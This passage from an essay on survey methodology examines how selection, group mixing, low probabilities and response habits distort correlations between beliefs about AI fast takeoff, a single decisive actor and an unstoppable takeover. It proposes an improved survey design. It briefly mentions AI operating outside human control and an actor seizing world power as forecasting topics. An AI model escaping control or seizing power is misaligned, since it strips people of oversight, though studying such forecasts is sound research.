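Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 expect a fast takeoff and 30 expect a single decisive actor, and that the two beliefs are unrelated. Then 9 people hold both, 21 hold only the first, 21 hold only the second and 49 hold neither. Now suppose a survey reaches only the 51 people who hold at least one, perhaps because either belief is enough to draw someone into AI safety. Of the 30 respondents who expect a fast takeoff, 30% also expect a single actor. All of the other 21 do, since otherwise they wouldn't be in the survey. The correlation (phi) among respondents is −0.70, even though the two beliefs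 are unrelated in the full group of 100.

Selection can also create a positive correlation, as in the earlier example of a study that recruited only people who held both beliefs or neither. It can weaken a real correlation too, by leaving less variation to measure. If two beliefs correlate at 0.5 across a population and a survey reaches only the half with the higher answers on one of them, the correlation falls to about 0.33.

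This makes it hard to interpret one of the few published correlations between two beliefs about AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives results for 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The correlation between the expected year of AGI and this probability was −0.25, with a 95% interval of about −0.48 to 0.01 for a sample of 59.

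One commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. If those who do mostly think AGI would be extremely dangerous whenever it came, then the meeting lacked people with both distant timelines and low risk estimates. The link between short timelines and high risk estimates would then be stronger outside the meeting than inside it.

### An audience at Harvard

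A self-selected group can be very different from the researchers in the large surveys. In March 2026, Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then presented counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares these respondents' answers with those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

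| Group | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 50% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience, after the event | 70% | 56.9% |

The gap could also have causes other than self-selection. Respondents to the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and they chose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number. AI had also advanced considerably since 2023.

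Another question, worded identically in several surveys, was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The decision to attend this talk might explain the audience's concern, since attending Harvard evidently doesn't.

The study also shows how quickly a correlation can appear. Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with their risk estimates. Afterwards, the rank correlation was −0.25. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. If an hour's discussion can produce a correlation, a talk or book that presents the three beliefs as one story could strengthen the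 correlations between them.

### Groups with different averages

Mixing groups can create a correlation between beliefs that are unrelated within each group. Suppose half the respondents come from a community where 60% expect a fast takeoff and 60% expect a single actor, and the other half come from one where 10% hold each belief. Within each community, the two beliefs are unrelated. In the combined sample, 35% hold each belief and 18.5% hold both, compared with the 12.25% we would expect if the beliefs were unrelated, so phi is 0.27. If instead 60% of the first community expected a fast takeoff and 10% expected a single actor, and the second community had the reverse, phi would be −0.27.

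The combined figure correctly describes the mixture. In the first case, someone who expects a fast takeoff is more likely to expect a single actor, if we don't know which community they belong to. But the figure depends on how many people the survey recruited from each community, so researchers should also report the correlation within each community.

### Answers close to zero

Many forecasters give very low probabilities to AI catastrophes, which lets a few high answers dominate an ordinary correlation.

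| Forecaster | Fast takeoff | Unstoppable strike |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 0.01% |
| D | 50% | 50% |

The correlation between these columns is above 0.99, entirely because of D. Among the other three people, those who think a fast takeoff is more likely think an unstoppable strike is less likely.

One remedy is to convert each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, the distance from 1% to 0.1% is about the same as the distance from 50% to 9%, because the odds fall about tenfold in each case. The correlation between the log-odds is 0.54, but the rank correlation is 0.2.

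Log-odds have their own problem, because some people answer exactly zero, which becomes minus infinity. Another commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* looked at forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Leaving out seven people who had answered zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. An analyst could replace each zero with a very small number, but the correlation might then depend on the number chosen. Rank correlation avoids this by treating all the zeros as tied at the lowest rank.

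Estimates also depend on the answer format. The tournament's organisers surveyed the public about the chance of extinction and got estimates about a million times lower when they asked for odds, with examples of rare events for comparison, than when they asked for percentages.

### Habits and overlapping questions

Some people give high numbers whenever a survey asks how likely something is, and others give low ones. Suppose two beliefs are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each person's habit adds the same amount to both answers, and this amount has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the answers is 0.2:

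$\dfrac{10^2}{20^2 + 10^2} = 0.2$

Researchers can detect the habit by asking questions about unrelated subjects. Suppose answers about a fast takeoff and a single actor correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.2 with answers about earthquakes and elections. If the habit affects all these answers equally, removing it leaves a correlation of (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.38, between the two AI beliefs.

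The LEAP survey has a partial control for people who give high probabilities to everything. It asked about a catastrophe caused by AI and one of the same size from *any* cause. The Forecasting Research Institute then divided each person's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. These shares stay the same if someone doubles every probability, so anyone looking for a correlation between fear of AI and another belief could use them instead of the raw probabilities.

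Overlapping questions can also create a correlation between unrelated beliefs. Suppose 30% of people expect a single decisive actor, 30% expect an unstoppable strike, and the two beliefs are unrelated. If the first question asks only about a single actor, and the second asks whether "a single actor will seize power and nobody will be able to stop it", only the 9% who hold both beliefs will say yes to the second. Phi between the two sets of answers will be 0.48. Requiring answers to add up to a fixed total, as with the six scenarios in the 2020 survey, usually pushes correlations down instead.

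### The closest existing surveys

No survey found so far asks the same people separately about all three beliefs. The closest is *Scenario Mapping*, an anonymous online questionnaire for a master's thesis on AI risk. It covers 16 topics, with three or four conditions for each and a general timeframe of 2045 to 2100. Respondents rate each condition's impact on civilisation and its likelihood, with likelihood ranging from "very unlikely" (5–20%) to "very likely" (80–95%).

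| Belief | Conditions that respondents rate |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Slow (decades), moderate (years) or fast (hours, days or months) |
| Single decisive actor | Advanced AI widely distributed, moderately distributed or "concentrated in one lab" |
| Unstoppable strike | None |

*Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023) appears to be the resulting study. With the individual ratings, anyone could check whether people who rate a fast takeoff as likely also expect one lab to control advanced AI.

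That correlation would need careful interpretation. A lab could be the only one with advanced AI and still have to obey its government, so "concentrated in one lab" is a weaker condition than having a single decisive actor. Respondents are also told to consider plausibility more than probability, and they cannot answer below 5%. The timelines question mentions "an unexpected hard takeoff" as a possibility, so its wording alone could link answers about timelines to answers about takeoff speed.

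However, the format can help detect a tendency to give high ratings. Respondents rate each of the three takeoff speeds separately, even though the speeds are mutually exclusive. Someone who calls all three "likely" has given them probabilities that total at least 180%, which suggests that tendency.

Two newer surveys each cover one part of the question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked when AGI would arrive and when it would lead to superintelligence. The median answers were 2032 and 2038, and the median gap was five years, although 20 people said AGI would never lead to superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The published results on timelines and control include nothing about a single actor. The team releases only aggregate data because it promised confidentiality, but it could still publish the correlation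 between each person's gap and the chance they gave of AI operating outside human control.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire asks experts how concentrated the most advanced AI will be by 2035. The most concentrated answer still has two or three actors able to build it. A separate question offers dominance by the United States or China as possible outcomes. No question covers takeoff speed or an unstoppable strike.

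### A survey that could answer the question

An adequate survey would use a separate question for each belief. All three would assume that AI already matches the best human professionals at every kind of mental work:

- **Fast takeoff:** How likely is it that, within three years of that point, AI will vastly outperform the best human teams in every field of research and strategy?
- **Single decisive actor:** How likely is it that, within ten years of that point, one AI system, company or state will be so far ahead that no other can restrain it?
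- **Unstoppable strike:** Suppose one or more AI systems, companies or states try to take control of the world. How likely is it that everyone else, acting together, will be unable to prevent or reverse this?

The words "one or more" keep the third question from implying a single actor. The question is conditional on an attempt, so people who think nobody would try can still say whether it would succeed.

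Respondents would then answer conditional questions like those suggested earlier for the LEAP panel. They would estimate the chance of a single leading actor after a fast takeoff and after a slower one. They would also estimate the chance that a strike succeeds under each of the four combinations of fast or slow takeoff and one or several leading actors. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* also puts takeoff speed before the number of leading actors in a model of AI risk that starts with competitive pressure and ends with alignment.

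The conditional answers would also help detect carelessness. If someone gives a single actor an 80% chance after a fast takeoff and 10% after a slower one, their overall estimate must be between 10% and 80%. A random half of the respondents should see the conditional questions first, to show whether seeing them first changes the other answers.

A survey needs two kinds of control question. Questions about earthquakes or elections would measure respondents' habit of giving high or low numbers. Questions about AI's benefits, such as cures for major diseases, would measure a general expectation that AI will change the world. Respondents should also answer the three main questions again a few weeks later, so that researchers can estimate how reliable the answers are.

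The sample should include machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, superforecasters, economists and security specialists. The invitation shouldn't mention takeover or extinction. The organisers should publish each person's anonymised answers along with their profession.

A survey of about 85 people would have 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.3, meaning that four out of five such surveys would find a statistically significant result. Measuring a correlation of 0.4 to within about 0.1 would take around 270 people. These figures refer to the correlation between people's answers, which is weaker than the correlation between their beliefs because the answers are noisy. If the questions had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.16, and detecting it would take about 290 people.

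Comparing correlations across groups also requires a large sample. If the correlation were 0.5 among safety researchers and 0.2 among machine-learning researchers, a survey would need about 134 people from each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2020 survey invited only slightly more safety and governance researchers than that, and 44% of them didn't reply.

### What each explanation predicts

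| Explanation | The three beliefs across people | Links with control questions | Chance of a single actor, given a fast or a slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept Bostrom's argument | Usually strongly linked | Weak | Much higher after a fast takeoff |
| A fast takeoff is one of several routes to a single actor | Most who expect a fast takeoff expect a single actor, but not the reverse | Weak | High after a fast takeoff, and substantial after a slower one |
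| The beliefs spread as a package | Strongly linked overall, less so within each community | Weak | Probably similar |
| Some people expect AI to matter more | Linked | Strong for AI's benefits, weak for earthquakes | Similar |
| Some people give higher numbers | Linked | Equally strong for all subjects | Similar |
| The beliefs are separate | Unrelated | Weak | Similar |

Several explanations could be partly true at once. People might learn the beliefs as a package and also find the argument convincing, for example.

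Even if everyone accepts Bostrom's argument, the correlation across people depends on what they disagree about. If everyone gives a single actor an 80% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance after a slower one, but they disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is, their answers about takeoff and a single actor will have a correlation of 1. If they agree on how likely a fast takeoff is but disagree about its consequences, the correlation can't be calculated because the takeoff answers don't vary. In both cases, asking how likely a single actor is after each kind of takeoff would show how people reason.
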